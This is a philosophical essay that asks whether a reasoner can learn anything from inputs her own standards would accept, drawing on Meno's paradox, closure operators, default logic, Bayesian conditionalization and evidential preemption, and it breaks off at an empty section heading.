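# Whether a reasoner can learn anything new from inputs it would already accept

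## The problem and the terms it needs

Epistemology, the study of knowledge and the grounds for belief, has an old puzzle about learning. If a person accepts only what fits the way she already reasons, it is unclear how anything from outside could teach her something new. The puzzle becomes sharper when someone else decides what to tell her and has promised to stay within her standards.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to put her savings into her brother's restaurant, and she asks a friend who works as an adviser. He knows how easily advisers can persuade people, so he promises to tell her only things that her own standards would accept, which excludes anything she would consider gossip or a trick argument. She asks how he could then change her mind, since surely she already knows, or could have worked out without him, anything her standards would accept, and he has promised to tell her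 nothing else.

He might answer that he can show her the restaurant's accounts, which she has never seen. That is a fair answer for accounts, but it is less clear that it covers arguments, unfamiliar ideas, or a change in what she cares about. The argument behind her question is a reconstruction. Philosophers have written a good deal about its parts, but mostly separately and in different vocabularies, so it helps to fix one set of terms.

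### Terms

The woman's *reasoning policy* is all her dispositions to accept, reject or draw conclusions from what she encounters. She trusts audited accounts, discounts her brother's forecasts, multiplies correctly and grows suspicious when anyone hurries her. She may not be able to state these dispositions, and many of them concern situations that will never arise. An *input* is anything that reaches her from outside, such as an observation, a report, an argument, a question or an experience. The definition is broad because even a question, which asserts nothing, can change what someone thinks. The *filter* is a rule that generalizes the adviser's promise. It allows a sender to send only inputs that the recipient's reasoning policy would accept.

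An input the woman "would accept" is one she would believe if it reached her, even if she does not believe it now and has never considered it. If "would accept" meant "already accepts", her worry would be true by definition and of no interest.

Accepting an input also differs from approving of its effect. Suppose the adviser shows her a photograph of the café her parents once ran. She correctly accepts it as genuine, and it makes her want to invest. To *endorse* such a change is to approve, by one's own reasoning policy, of being changed by the input. She may well think an old photograph should have no bearing on where her savings go. The adviser could therefore keep his promise and still influence her in a way she would object to.

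Her *reach* is everything that she could derive from her present beliefs by her present rules. If K is the set of her beliefs, her reach is written Cl(K), where Cl is short for "closure", the logicians' word for a set together with everything that follows from it. If she knows that the rent is 4,000 a month and that the lease binds the tenant for five years, the total of 240,000 is within her reach even if she has never done the multiplication. Reach does not depend on time or effort, so a theorem whose shortest proof would fill a library is within the reach of anyone who accepts the axioms and the rules. Real people are *bounded reasoners*, who can take only a limited number of inference steps and so derive only a small part of their reach. When the woman says that she "could have worked it out", the conclusion may be within her reach even though she would never have derived it.

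An input can change her beliefs, the policy by which she forms them, or her values, and an answer that holds for one may fail for another. The accounts may change a belief if she thought the restaurant made a profit last year and learns that it lost money. They may also change her policy. Until now she has judged a business by its best year, but after seeing how widely the years differ, she begins to judge by the average. Her values are the things she cares about for their own sake, and these can change too. After a long evening in the restaurant's kitchen, she cares less about the return on her money and more about working beside her brother. When only a belief changes, her policy stays the same and she can use it to judge the input. When the policy itself changes, it is hard to say whether she should assess the change by the old policy or the new one. A change of value need not correct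 any mistake about the facts.

Much of the theory of belief change treats belief as a matter of degree. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, with 0 for certainty that a claim is false and 1 for certainty that it is true. A *prior* is the credence that a person holds before a given input arrives; writers also use the word for the credences with which a reasoner starts out, before any evidence at all. *Conditionalization* is a rule for getting from old credences to new ones. On learning E, the new credence in H equals the old credence in H given E, which is

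P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

provided that P(E) is above 0. In words, the reasoner takes all the credence that she had placed on E and asks what fraction of it lay on possibilities in which H was true as well. Every quantity on the right-hand side is an old credence. Someone who follows the rule has thus settled how she will respond to E before E arrives, although she has not settled whether it will arrive.

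### Meno's dilemma

The best-known early version of the woman's worry is in Plato's *Meno* (1924, translated by W. R. M. Lamb). Plato probably wrote the dialogue about 385 BCE, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*. Socrates and Meno, a young aristocrat from Thessaly, are trying to say what virtue is. Meno offers several definitions, and Socrates refutes them by drawing out other things that Meno admits. Meno loses patience and asks how Socrates will look for something when he has no knowledge of what it is, and how, if he happens to find it, he will know that it is the thing he did not know.

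Socrates restates the complaint as a dilemma. A man cannot inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for. Plato may have used the puzzle before. Benjamin Jowett, in the introduction to an older translation now online as Plato's *Meno* (1999), places an earlier appearance in his dialogue the *Euthydemus*.

Gail Fine, a scholar of ancient philosophy, finds two difficulties in Meno's questions, according to a review of her book *The Possibility of Inquiry* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The first is about targeting, since an inquirer who knows nothing about a thing has nothing to aim at. The second is about recognition, since such an inquirer could meet the thing and fail to realise it. Fordham University's teaching page *Meno's Paradox* illustrates the recognition problem with the word "chiliagon". Someone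 with no idea what a chiliagon is cannot tell whether the right definition is a polygon with a thousand angles or one with a thousand and one.

The woman with the savings hardly has a targeting problem, because her adviser brings things to her and she does not have to search. She still has a recognition problem, because she must judge whatever he brings by her current policy. If something he brings is new enough, she may have no way of telling that it is right.

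The dilemma does not depend on Plato's own theories. Carpenter and Ganeri (2009), in *Can You Seek The Answer To This Question?*, point out that Śabara, a Sanskrit commentator of about 400 CE, raised it too. If people know well what moral duty is, he wrote, they will not inquire into it, and if they do not know, they will inquire still less. Carpenter and Ganeri see no sign that any Indian author had read the Greek discussion. Śabara answered that people already hold conflicting views of duty, and that inquiry consists in deciding between them. On his account, these conflicting views give the inquirer the material needed to start.

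### Recollection and the slave boy

Socrates replies with a story he heard from priests and priestesses. In the story, the soul is immortal, has lived many times and has seen everything there is, so what people call learning is really recollection. When Meno asks for proof, Socrates calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never been taught geometry.

Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks a boy how long the side of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says it must be twice as long. Socrates extends the drawing, and the boy sees that a four-foot side gives sixteen square feet, not eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he does not know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make a large one and draws a diagonal across each, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the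 middle. The boy counts four half-squares in the tilted square and two in the original, so the tilted square has an area of eight square feet, and its side is the diagonal of the original square.

Socrates insists that he has only asked questions, and Meno agrees that every opinion was the boy's own. This is true of the answers, which the boy could check by looking and counting, but Socrates supplied the diagonals. The boy had guessed whole numbers, while the correct length is about 2.83 feet, and he gave no sign that he would have thought of drawing that line himself. Arguably, the result was within his reach, but as a bounded reasoner he needed somebody to direct him to the right steps. Socrates credits the boy with true opinions, newly stirred up as if in a dream, but not yet with knowledge. He says the boy would gain knowledge if people asked him the same questions many times in different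 forms.

Recollection does not fully explain learning. Carpenter and Ganeri object that it does not account for how the soul first acquired its knowledge, or for what a person now needs in order to recover it. Socrates himself says that he cannot confidently assert most of what he has said, and that he would fight only for the claim that people are better and braver if they believe they should inquire into what they do not know. Dresher's *Meno's paradox and the acquisition of grammar* sets out a later version of the idea, from the linguist Noam Chomsky, in which what children know about grammar without being taught comes from genetic inheritance instead of a former life.

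### The modern reply

Many modern commentators resolve the dilemma without appealing to a former life. Carpenter and Ganeri argue that it equivocates on "knowing". Inquiry is pointless only for someone who knows everything about the thing in question, and impossible only for someone who has no idea what sort of thing it is. People with hazy ideas, educated guesses or partial knowledge fall between these extremes, and they inquire all the time. Carpenter and Ganeri also cite Aristotle, who held that a learner can know what he is learning in one sense and not know it in another. The woman who has never multiplied out the rent is in a similar position.

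Fine's version relies on true belief. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, she takes knowledge in the *Meno* to be true belief plus an account that explains it, so a person who disclaims knowledge may still have many true beliefs. The slave boy, for example, believed that a square has four equal sides, and he could use such beliefs to rule out wrong answers. In the twentieth century Michael Polanyi argued that the paradox could be solved only by appeal to "tacit" knowledge, which a person has but cannot make explicit. Bradie replied in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* that Polanyi's formulation of the paradox is easy to overturn without appealing to tacit knowledge.

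The reply is convincing for ordinary searches. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, gives the example of lost keys, whose owner knows what they are but not where they are, and recognises them on sight. A mathematician looking for a proof knows the result she wants to prove and how proofs work. In such cases the seeker can test a possible answer without already having the right one.

Ebrey doubts that this answers Meno's challenge. When Socrates says that he does "not know at all" what virtue is, he means that he cannot define it, and neither he nor Meno thinks that his mind is blank on the subject. Socrates also holds that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know its parts, before knowing what it is. The seeker therefore has none of the clues that help with the keys, because he would need the definition he is looking for to check any proposed one. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical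 Reviews* doubts Fine's reading for a different reason. Meno seems to have distinguished knowledge from correct belief before Socrates ever spoke to him, so pointing out the distinction would hardly have answered him. Ariza (2025), in *Initiating Inquiry In Plato's Meno*, argues that Socratic questioning is not enough even to start an inquiry, and that recollection must also play a part.

The modern reply therefore settles some cases for the woman with the savings and leaves others open. If the question is whether the restaurant lost money last year, she knows what would count as an answer and can recognise one in the accounts. But if the adviser wants her to adopt a better way of judging businesses, she has to assess it using the way he thinks she should give up.

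### Why anyone would want the filter

Despite this difficulty, the adviser's promise is appealing because it seems to respect the other person's judgement. An adviser who keeps it does not have to claim that his standards are better than hers, and two people with quite different standards can still help each other under it. The promise also seems to prevent manipulation. Lies, threats and flattery commonly work by bypassing a person's judgement, which seems impossible if everything sent to her must satisfy that judgement first. The photograph of the café suggests that this protection may be incomplete.

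The filter allows anything that the recipient would accept, but Socrates follows a stricter rule here, using only what Meno already grants. He tells Meno that among friends, one should answer truly and also use points that the other person acknowledges he knows. Meno does not feel respected by this, and after Socrates uses his admissions to refute his definitions, he complains that Socrates is bewitching him and compares him to the torpedo fish, which numbs whoever touches it. Later, when the boy has run out of guesses, Socrates returns to the comparison and says the shock has done the boy no harm, since the boy used to think he knew and would now be glad to find out.

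Another exchange shows a drawback of fitting one's words to the listener. Plato has Socrates define shape as the limit of a solid, using only terms that Meno has just accepted. Meno then demands a definition of colour, and Socrates gives one in the style of Gorgias, the teacher of rhetoric whom Meno admires. Meno is delighted, but Socrates remarks that he probably likes it because its terms are familiar, and that the definition of shape was better.

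## The argument that nothing new can get through

The woman with the savings doubts that her adviser can keep his promise and still change her mind. Her doubt rests on a short argument. Let K be her beliefs, x something the adviser sends, and K ∪ {x} her beliefs with x added.

1. The adviser sends x only if she could accept x.
2. Whatever she could accept lies in Cl(K), her reach. This is the *reach premise*.
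3. If x lies in Cl(K), then Cl(K ∪ {x}) = Cl(K). This is the *closure premise*, and it means that hearing something within her reach leaves her reach as it was.

So nothing the adviser sends extends her reach. This conclusion follows from the premises, and it applies to a long conversation as well as a single remark, because her reach is the same after each remark as it was before.

Honest advisers do change people's minds, so anyone who accepts the conclusion has to explain how. If her reach stays fixed, the part of it that she has worked out can still change. The adviser can affect that part by *selective presentation*, such as mentioning the rent and leaving out the busy summer. He can also prompt a *novel combination*. Perhaps she knows that the lease binds the tenant for five years and that her brother plans to emigrate in three, but has never put the two facts together. These two routes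 overlap, since a well-timed mention of one fact often leads a listener to connect it to another. The remaining route is *non-rational influence*, such as the photograph of her parents' café, which changes her without giving her a reason.

An adviser can change a bounded reasoner's mind by choosing which facts to present or by combining them in new ways. Neither method works on an ideal reasoner. She has already drawn every conclusion within her reach, so nobody can remind her of one or help her connect two facts. If the argument is sound, the closer a person comes to reasoning perfectly, the more she should suspect any change of mind that an adviser causes.

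### The closure premise for an ideal reasoner

An ideal deductive reasoner applies the rules of logic without error or limit. The set of conclusions she can deduce from given premises has three properties, which together make Cl a closure operator. The sign ⊆ means "is part of".

- Inclusion: K ⊆ Cl(K). She can derive whatever she already believes.
- Monotony: if K ⊆ L, then Cl(K) ⊆ Cl(L). Extra beliefs never cost her a conclusion.
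- Idempotence: Cl(Cl(K)) = Cl(K). Once she has derived everything she can, starting again from the results yields nothing more.

The closure premise follows from inclusion, monotony and idempotence. Suppose that x lies in Cl(K). By inclusion, K ⊆ Cl(K), so K ∪ {x} ⊆ Cl(K). Monotony then gives Cl(K ∪ {x}) ⊆ Cl(Cl(K)), and by idempotence Cl(Cl(K)) = Cl(K), so adding x gives her no new conclusions. She also loses none, because K ⊆ K ∪ {x} and so, by monotony, Cl(K) ⊆ Cl(K ∪ {x}). Therefore Cl(K ∪ {x}) = Cl(K).

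The lease example shows why this is unsurprising. If the adviser tells her the total rent, she can conclude that it exceeds her savings of 200,000. But she could already have worked out the total herself and drawn the same conclusion. In general, if she can derive x herself, she can derive anything that follows from x by deriving x first.

The theorem concerns only the claim x, so it leaves out the other effects an input can have. When the adviser states the total, she also learns that he said it, which she could not have derived from the lease, and she may wonder why he brought it up. Some inputs, such as questions, make no claim that she could add to K.

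### Conclusions that hold only normally

Much everyday reasoning is not monotonic. The woman may conclude that a restaurant makes money because it is full every night. If she then learns that the owner has not paid his suppliers for a year, she may withdraw that conclusion while still believing that the restaurant is full every night. Logicians call this default or nonmonotonic reasoning, and the proof above does not cover it.

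A similar result can still hold. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor study statements of the form "if α, normally β". They call a system of such statements *cumulative* if it meets a few conditions, two of which matter here.

- Cut: if α normally brings β, and α and β together normally bring γ, then α alone normally brings γ.
- Cautious Monotonicity: if α normally brings β and also normally brings γ, then α and β together still normally bring γ.

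They illustrate both with a racehorse called Fireball. Suppose people expect rain tonight, and that if it rains, Fireball should normally win tomorrow. By Cut, they should expect Fireball to win. Now suppose instead that they expect both rain and a win. By Cautious Monotonicity, they should still expect the win if it does rain.

Kraus and colleagues derive a close relative of the closure premise from the two rules together. If β normally follows from α, then α and β together have exactly the same plausible consequences as α alone. Cut ensures that learning what one already expected adds no conclusions, and Cautious Monotonicity ensures that it removes none.

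Kraus and colleagues report a proof by the logician David Makinson that default logic, one of the best-known systems of default reasoning, always satisfies Cut but sometimes breaks Cautious Monotonicity. Suppose that a reasoner has two defaults. One lets it presume p, provided that nothing it holds rules out p. The other lets it presume not-p once it holds "p or q", provided that nothing it holds rules out not-p. Starting with no information, it can use only the first default, which gives it p and therefore "p or q". The second default is then blocked. But if someone tells it "p or q" at the outset, it can use either default first, so a cautious reasoner that keeps only what holds either way will no longer conclude p. It has lost a belief by hearing something it would have concluded anyway. This is a problem for the view that such messages are harmless, but it does not refute the argument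 that they cannot enable a recipient to conclude anything new, because that argument depends on Cut.

Cut fails if "normally" means "with a probability above some threshold", as Kraus and colleagues point out. Suppose a gambler accepts a claim only when his credence in it is above 0.9. His credence in rain is 0.92. He gives the horse Fireball a 0.92 chance of winning if it rains and no chance if it doesn't. He accepts that it will rain, but his credence in a win is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, so he does not accept that Fireball will win. Then a friend at the racecourse rings to say that it is raining. The gambler's credence in a win rises to 0.92, so he now accepts that Fireball will win. He had already accepted that it would rain, but with some doubt, and the call removed that doubt.

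Some philosophers would say that this gambler reasons badly. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, objects to treating degrees of justification as probabilities, because reasoning from several premises then becomes nearly impossible. A pollster who is 0.99 sure of each of 100 independent answers would have a degree of justification of only about 0.37 for all of them together, so she could not state her own survey results, which Pollock finds absurd. Henry Kyburg accepted this consequence and called freely joining one's beliefs together "conjunctivitis". If Pollock is right, the gambler is a poor counterexample to Cut, and a defender of the argument need only consider reasoners who either believe a thing or do not.

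### Whether two good steps make a good chain

Cut may fail even for them. In *Must Good Reasoning Satisfy Cumulative Transitivity?*, Nair argues that nobody has shown that good reasoning must obey the rule, although nearly all logicians, computer scientists and philosophers assume it. Good reasoning here means, roughly, reasoning that leads from rational beliefs to rational beliefs. Nair considers only plain belief, not credences.

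One of Nair's examples is a known puzzle about "bootstrapping". A woman who has no view on whether her colour vision works watches a slide show. When a slide looks red to her, she concludes that it is red, and she does the same with other colours. After many slides she has a long record of slides that were the colour they looked, and from this record she infers that her colour vision is reliable. Inferring a slide's colour from its look seems fair, and so does inferring reliability from a good record. But the whole chain is plainly bad, because she has only checked her colour vision against itself.

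Most philosophers respond by rejecting one of the steps or accepting the chain. Nair offers a way to keep both steps and reject the chain. On this proposal, a record of successes supports reliability unless the belief that the slides had those colours rests solely on how they looked. The rule depends on how the reasoner came to hold her beliefs as well as on what they are. It distinguishes claims she has only inferred from those she has as starting points.

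An adviser can help someone learn something new even by telling her only what she has already inferred. Suppose that she judges the colour of each slide by looking at it, and a friend then tells her the true colour, which always matches her judgement. His reports give her a check that does not depend on her own eyes, so she may now conclude that her vision works. She could not have reached that conclusion just by thinking for longer.

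Nair answers several arguments for Cut. One is that many people find the rule obvious. But they also tend to find it obvious that one may reason from any premises to those same premises, and that if K supports every claim in L, and L supports y, then K supports y. Together, these two principles imply monotony. Someone who believes that birds normally fly, that Tweety is a bird, and that Tweety is a penguin could restate the first two beliefs and conclude from them that Tweety flies, ignoring the third. At least one of the two principles is therefore false, even though both seem obvious, so seeming obvious is weak support for Cut.

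Another defence of Cut comes from mathematics. Someone proves a result from the axioms and an extra assumption, someone else later proves the assumption from the axioms, and everyone counts the result as proved. That practice seems to need Cut. Nair replies that it needs only a narrower rule that allows chaining steps when the later step is deductively valid.

A more technical defence of Cut rests on the claim that K with x added supports y exactly when K supports "if x then y". Together with the usual rule for using "if" sentences, this claim yields Cut. According to Nair, it also yields monotony, which default reasoners cannot satisfy. Suppose that K supports y. Adding both x and y to K gives a set that trivially supports y, so K with y added supports "if x then y". By Cut, K alone supports "if x then y", and so K with x added supports y, whatever x may be.

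Nair claims only that the question is open, and a defender of the closure premise has a reasonable reply. The friend's messages give the woman a second source of evidence about the colours, so perhaps she received "the slide is red, on my friend's word", which she could not have inferred from the slide's look. Nair grants that one can restore Cut by labelling each claim with the way the reasoner holds it. But the argument still fails, because with the labels, the friend has sent her something that she could accept and that lay outside her reach, which makes the reach premise false.

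### Four senses of "could accept"

The reach premise has a simpler weakness, because "whatever she could accept" can mean at least four things.

| What "she could accept x" means | Example | Is the reach premise true? |
|---|---|---|
| She already believes x | The rent is 4,000 a month | Yes |
| She could derive x alone | Five years' rent comes to 240,000 | Yes |
| She would accept x if shown it | The restaurant lost money last year | No |
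| She would accept x after a change of policy | One should judge a business by its average year | No |

If the phrase covers only what she already believes, the premise is true because her reach includes her beliefs. If it covers what she could derive alone, the premise is true by definition, because that is what her reach means. On either reading, we learn nothing from the premise about how she would respond to the outside world.

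If "would already accept" means that she would believe something once shown it, the premise is false. She would believe audited accounts that recorded a loss, but she could not have worked out what they contained by thinking about the lease. The same is true of observation and testimony in general.

If it means what she would accept after a change of policy, the premise is false again, because what she can reach depends on her present rules, and reaching the claim might require different ones. On this reading, the filter would also exclude almost nothing, since for almost any claim, however foolish, somebody could imagine a policy under which she would accept it.

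The woman's original complaint shifts between these senses. "Already knew" refers to her beliefs and "could have worked out" to her reach, but "would accept" covers everything she would believe if the adviser showed it to her, which is far more. His promise used this wider sense. The argument sounds convincing because each premise is plausible in some sense, but no single sense makes the argument work against his promise. The reach premise is true if he may send only what she could derive alone, but that promise would be much stricter than the one he made and would prevent him from showing her the accounts. If he may send whatever she would accept on seeing it, he can show her the accounts, and the reach premise is false.

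She might reply that her policy had already settled how she would respond to the accounts. But she could not tell from the policy whether they would record a loss or a profit.

Shifting between the senses does little harm in one case, pure deduction. Suppose an ideal reasoner accepts a mathematical claim only when she sees a proof in which every step follows by rules she already uses from axioms she already accepts. She could then have written any proof she would accept, so "would accept if shown" and "could derive alone" cover the same claims. Both premises hold for her, and nothing the adviser sends can add to the claims she could derive alone.

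### A reasoner with two steps

The conclusion that nothing new can get through matters less for a bounded reasoner than it seems to, even in pure deduction. Suppose a reasoner believes A, A→B, B→C and C→D, where the arrow means "if … then". Its only rule is to infer Y from X and X→Y, and it can take only two steps. On its own, it derives B, then C, and stops before reaching D. If someone tells it C before it begins, it can derive D in one step.

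Cl₂(K) is the set of everything the reasoner can derive from K in at most two steps. C is in Cl₂(K) and D is not, but D is in Cl₂(K ∪ {C}). The closure premise is therefore false for Cl₂. Inclusion and monotony still hold, but idempotence fails, because D can be derived in two more steps from the results of the first two.

A defender of the argument can correctly answer that D was always within the reasoner's full reach, and that Cl(K) is the same before and after the message. But the reasoner that "would have reached D anyway" is a different one, with the same beliefs and rules but able to take more steps. Without the message, this reasoner would have stopped at C for good. So the argument's conclusion is true here, but the reasoner can still gain a belief it would never otherwise have had, by applying its own rule to premises it already held. Socrates did much the same for the slave boy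 when he drew the diagonals.

How much the message helps depends on how the reasoner comes to accept C. If it first derives C for itself, it uses both steps and has none left for D. If it takes C on trust, it saves those steps, but it would also have accepted a false claim from the same sender. It can avoid this choice only if it can check C in fewer steps than it would take to derive it.

The sender also gains some control over which conclusion the reasoner reaches. Suppose the reasoner also believes A→E, E→F and F→G, that D is a reason to invest in the restaurant, and that G is a reason not to. Telling it C leads it to D, and telling it F leads it to G. In either case it has one step left, which is too few to reach the other conclusion. With unlimited steps it would have reached both and could have weighed them.

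A reasoner that uses defaults may not end up believing D even with unlimited steps. Pollock observes that further reasoning, with no new information, can uncover an objection to a conclusion already drawn. *Justification and Defeat* separates what an agent is justified in believing, given the reasoning done so far, from what is warranted, which it describes as "justification in the limit". Suppose that the last conditional in the original chain is only "if C, normally D", and that the reasoner could discover in two steps from A that the present case is an exception. When told C, it derives D, takes one of those two steps, and stops. It still believes D, which one more step would have made it give up, even though the sender told it only what it could have derived alone.

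## New evidence under a fixed rule for updating

The woman with the savings could not have worked out from the lease how the restaurant did last year, but her policy can still determine in advance what she will conclude from the accounts. Let H be the claim that the restaurant will close within two years, and E the claim that its accounts show a loss for last year. Her credence in H is 0.2. She thinks the accounts would show a loss with probability 0.9 if the restaurant is going to close and 0.3 if it is not, since healthy restaurants sometimes have bad years. These figures divide her credence among four possibilities, according to whether H and E are each true or false.

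| | Loss (E) | No loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes (H) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Stays open | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

If the adviser shows her a loss, only the first column remains, and her credence in H becomes 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43. If he shows her a profit, it becomes 0.02/0.58, or about 0.03. These figures assume that he would show her the accounts whatever was in them; if he chose which evidence to show, the calculation would be different. She endorses either change because she already updates by conditionalization, so she can learn something she could not have reached on her own while following a rule she already accepts.

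### Conservation of expected evidence

Before she sees the accounts, she can work out the average of the two credences she might end up with, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is:

0.42 × (0.18/0.42) + 0.58 × (0.02/0.58) = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2

The average is the credence she started with. This holds for any figures, because her credence in H is the sum of the part in the first column and the part in the second. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, gives the usual name for the result and points out that it covers the size of a change as well as its direction. Here, a 0.42 chance that her credence rises by about 0.23 balances a 0.58 chance that it falls by about 0.17.

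Nobody can coherently expect evidence to raise her credence on average, because if she did, she should have raised it already. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* opens with a violation of this rule. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, wrote in 1631 that the courts took an evil life as proof of guilt and a good life as proof too, since witches pretend to be virtuous. Both fear and calm counted against a prisoner. If either answer to a question would raise a judge's credence in guilt, his credence is too low before he asks, and he has no need to ask.

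The rule restricts only what she herself can expect. The adviser has read the accounts, so he may know which way her opinion will change.

### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a related rule, the *reflection principle*, about a person's own future opinions. It says that her credence in H today, supposing that her credence in H tomorrow will be x, should be x. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. The woman satisfies the principle if she is sure that she will see the accounts and conditionalize on them. Her credence will be 0.43 tomorrow only if the accounts show a loss, and her credence today, supposing that they show a loss, is 0.43.

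The principle fails when she has reason to distrust her future self. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that the critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. Elga separates two complaints. Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that he can drive well, and he is right not to share that confidence now. Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it in a year, but he should not doubt it today. In Joe's case the trouble is lost information, and Elga repairs the principle by having him defer to what his future self would think if given the information he now has:

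P(H given that I will have credences P′) = P′(H given X)

X is whatever he knows now but will have forgotten by then. Joe's future self would be confident about breakfast if he still remembered the sushi, so Joe should be confident too. This repair doesn't help in Bob's case, because his judgement will be impaired. Elga also thinks it is hardly ever reasonable to defer completely to anyone, even oneself. Someone who learned that tomorrow he would expect it to rain eggplants should conclude that he was about to go mad.

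The woman can use the principle to tell which changes in her credence she endorses. She may foresee that an evening of wine with her brother would leave her 0.95 sure that the restaurant will thrive. She does not treat this as a reason to be confident now, though she would if she expected to reach the same credence by reading the accounts.

### The value of free information

She has reason to want the accounts as well as to accept them. Suppose she is considering investing 150,000, which she will lose if the restaurant closes but which will earn her 50,000 if it stays open. On her present credences, investing has an expected gain of 0.8 × 50,000 − 0.2 × 150,000, or 10,000, so she would invest without further information. If she looks at the accounts first and finds a loss, investing has a negative expected value, so she keeps her money. If she finds no loss, she invests. Looking first therefore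 has an expected gain of 0.56 × 50,000 − 0.02 × 150,000, or 25,000.

L. J. Savage and I. J. Good each proved that free information never has negative expected value for someone who conditionalizes, as Graves (1989) recounts in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. Whatever she learns, she can still make the choice she would have made without it. She changes her choice only when another looks better by her new credences, and because those credences average out to her old ones, being able to change cannot lower her expected gain. It raises her expected gain if some result she thinks possible would make another choice strictly better.

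Graves extended the proof to evidence that leaves a person unsure what she has seen. If she glimpses the accounts in poor light and becomes 0.7 sure that they show a loss, Richard Jeffrey's rule gives her a credence in H of 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.03, or about 0.31. Graves's result implies that she should welcome even this glimpse if it is free.

Her actual result can still differ from her expected gain. The table gives a probability of 0.24 that the restaurant shows a loss and then survives. In that case, looking at the accounts costs her 50,000 that she would otherwise have earned, though she would have reasoned well and simply been unlucky.

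### What the prior had already fixed

A defender of the argument can reply that the adviser has not really told her anything new. Her credences had already fixed how she would respond to a loss or a profit before he opened the accounts. He told her which one the accounts showed, and she reached a new conclusion by following what was, in effect, a plan she already had.

A fixed rule for updating determines what a reasoner will believe after each possible input, but the reasoner can still learn something new from the input that arrives. The scale on a thermometer fixes what every height of the mercury means, but nobody can learn the temperature without looking at the mercury. Similarly, two women who follow the same rule may end up with opposite beliefs because they went to different restaurants.

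Following a fixed plan can also change someone's credence a great deal. The investor's credence of 0.2 in H is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4, and finding a loss multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Suppose she finds five warning signs, each providing evidence as strong as the loss and each independent of the others given whether the restaurant will close. Her odds become 243 to 4 and her credence about 0.98. A more optimistic investor who began at 0.01 would pass 0.99 after nine such signs. The two could end up in close agreement without either changing how she reasons.

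However, she cannot learn by following this plan that 0.9 and 0.3 were the wrong figures unless she had already given some credence to others, and she cannot learn about any hypothesis missing from her prior. The defender is therefore right that evidence of this kind does not change her method. But it does give her facts, which may be all she needs to answer a question such as whether to invest.

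The reply also assumes that she plans more than real people do. A bounded reasoner has not worked out her response to every letter a supplier might send. When a letter arrives, she may have to think about what it means, and her own response may surprise her.

### Credences of zero

Some policies allow no correction on a given question. The simplest assigns credence 0 to H. The credence in "H and E" cannot exceed the credence in H, so it is also 0, and conditionalizing on any E that had positive credence leaves H at 0. Conservation of expected evidence gives the same result, because the possible later credences in H must average 0, and since none can be negative, all of them must be 0.

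Evidence can raise a very low credence, but not a credence of 0. Someone who gives H one chance in a million will think it more likely than not after thirteen signs that each triple her odds, while someone at 0 will stay there however many signs she sees. The person at 0 will also place no value on the accounts as a guide to whether the restaurant will close, since she is certain that they cannot change her view.

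A reasoner who gives a possibility a credence of 0 has not broken the rule for updating, and the laws of probability allow her prior. Her fault, if she has one, is that she ruled out something her evidence left open. A restaurant owner who gives no credence to his restaurant's closing is unreasonable in this way, however correctly he updates. Credences of 0 are harder to avoid when the possibilities form a continuum. For example, someone who spreads her credence evenly over a dartboard gives 0 to each exact point, even though the dart must land somewhere. She can still learn roughly where it landed.

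### Warnings about critics

A person's credence can be well above 0 and still not change in response to evidence that someone has told her to expect. Suppose the brother says, "Your adviser will tell you the restaurant is in trouble, but I'm telling you it's sound." Endre Begby calls this *evidential preemption* in his 2021 paper *Evidential Preemption*. He starts from the idea that a hearer who is justified in believing a speaker may also assume that the speaker has taken proper account of a large and representative body of evidence. If so, she may accept the brother's warning along with his claim. When the adviser later says what the brother predicted, she has already allowed for it, so her credence doesn't change.

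Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that this overlooks the warning's effect at the moment the hearer receives it. If a stranger says that it is 2 p.m. but that others may say 4 p.m., the hearer should trust her less than if she had simply given the time. A law professor who says that other law professors will disagree with her also gives the hearer a reason to doubt her. When the critics do speak, they have no further effect on the hearer's view because he should already have taken their disagreement into account. On Butzer's account, the warning only makes him count that disagreement earlier.

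The figures from the accounts can show where the two views differ. Suppose the woman thinks her adviser would call the restaurant troubled with probability 0.9 if it is going to close and 0.3 if it is not. If she learns from her brother only that the adviser will say so, her credence in H should rise to 0.43 before she gives any weight to her brother's own assurance. But she may take her brother to mean that the adviser dislikes restaurants and would call this one troubled whatever its prospects. Then both probabilities become 0.9, and the adviser's verdict leaves her credence at 0.2. The verdict has no effect in this case because of her belief about the adviser's reliability, and her brother needs to have earned her trust on that point.

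Begby has defended a case of roughly this sort in a reply that Butzer quotes. He imagines that Smith tells a hearer that Jones will disagree with him. The hearer has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones. Begby takes Smith to be letting the hearer know that Jones is unreliable. Butzer answers that the hearer has also learned that a seemingly sincere person will disagree with Smith, which should count for at least a little.

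Another critic, Thomas Kelly, objects that preemption would make too much depend on who speaks first. He argues that if a coin toss decides which of two equally good experts a person meets, it should not also decide which one she believes. Begby agrees about the coin toss but suspects that order may matter when evidence concerns the reliability of other evidence. Order makes no difference for a strict conditionalizer, whose credence in H given two reports is the same whichever came first.

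A woman who discounts what her adviser says because of her brother's warning may be reasoning well. If her brother has usually been right about such people but is wrong this time, she is unlucky. She is irrational if she had no good reason to trust him about the adviser, or if she gives the disagreement no weight.

### Echo chambers

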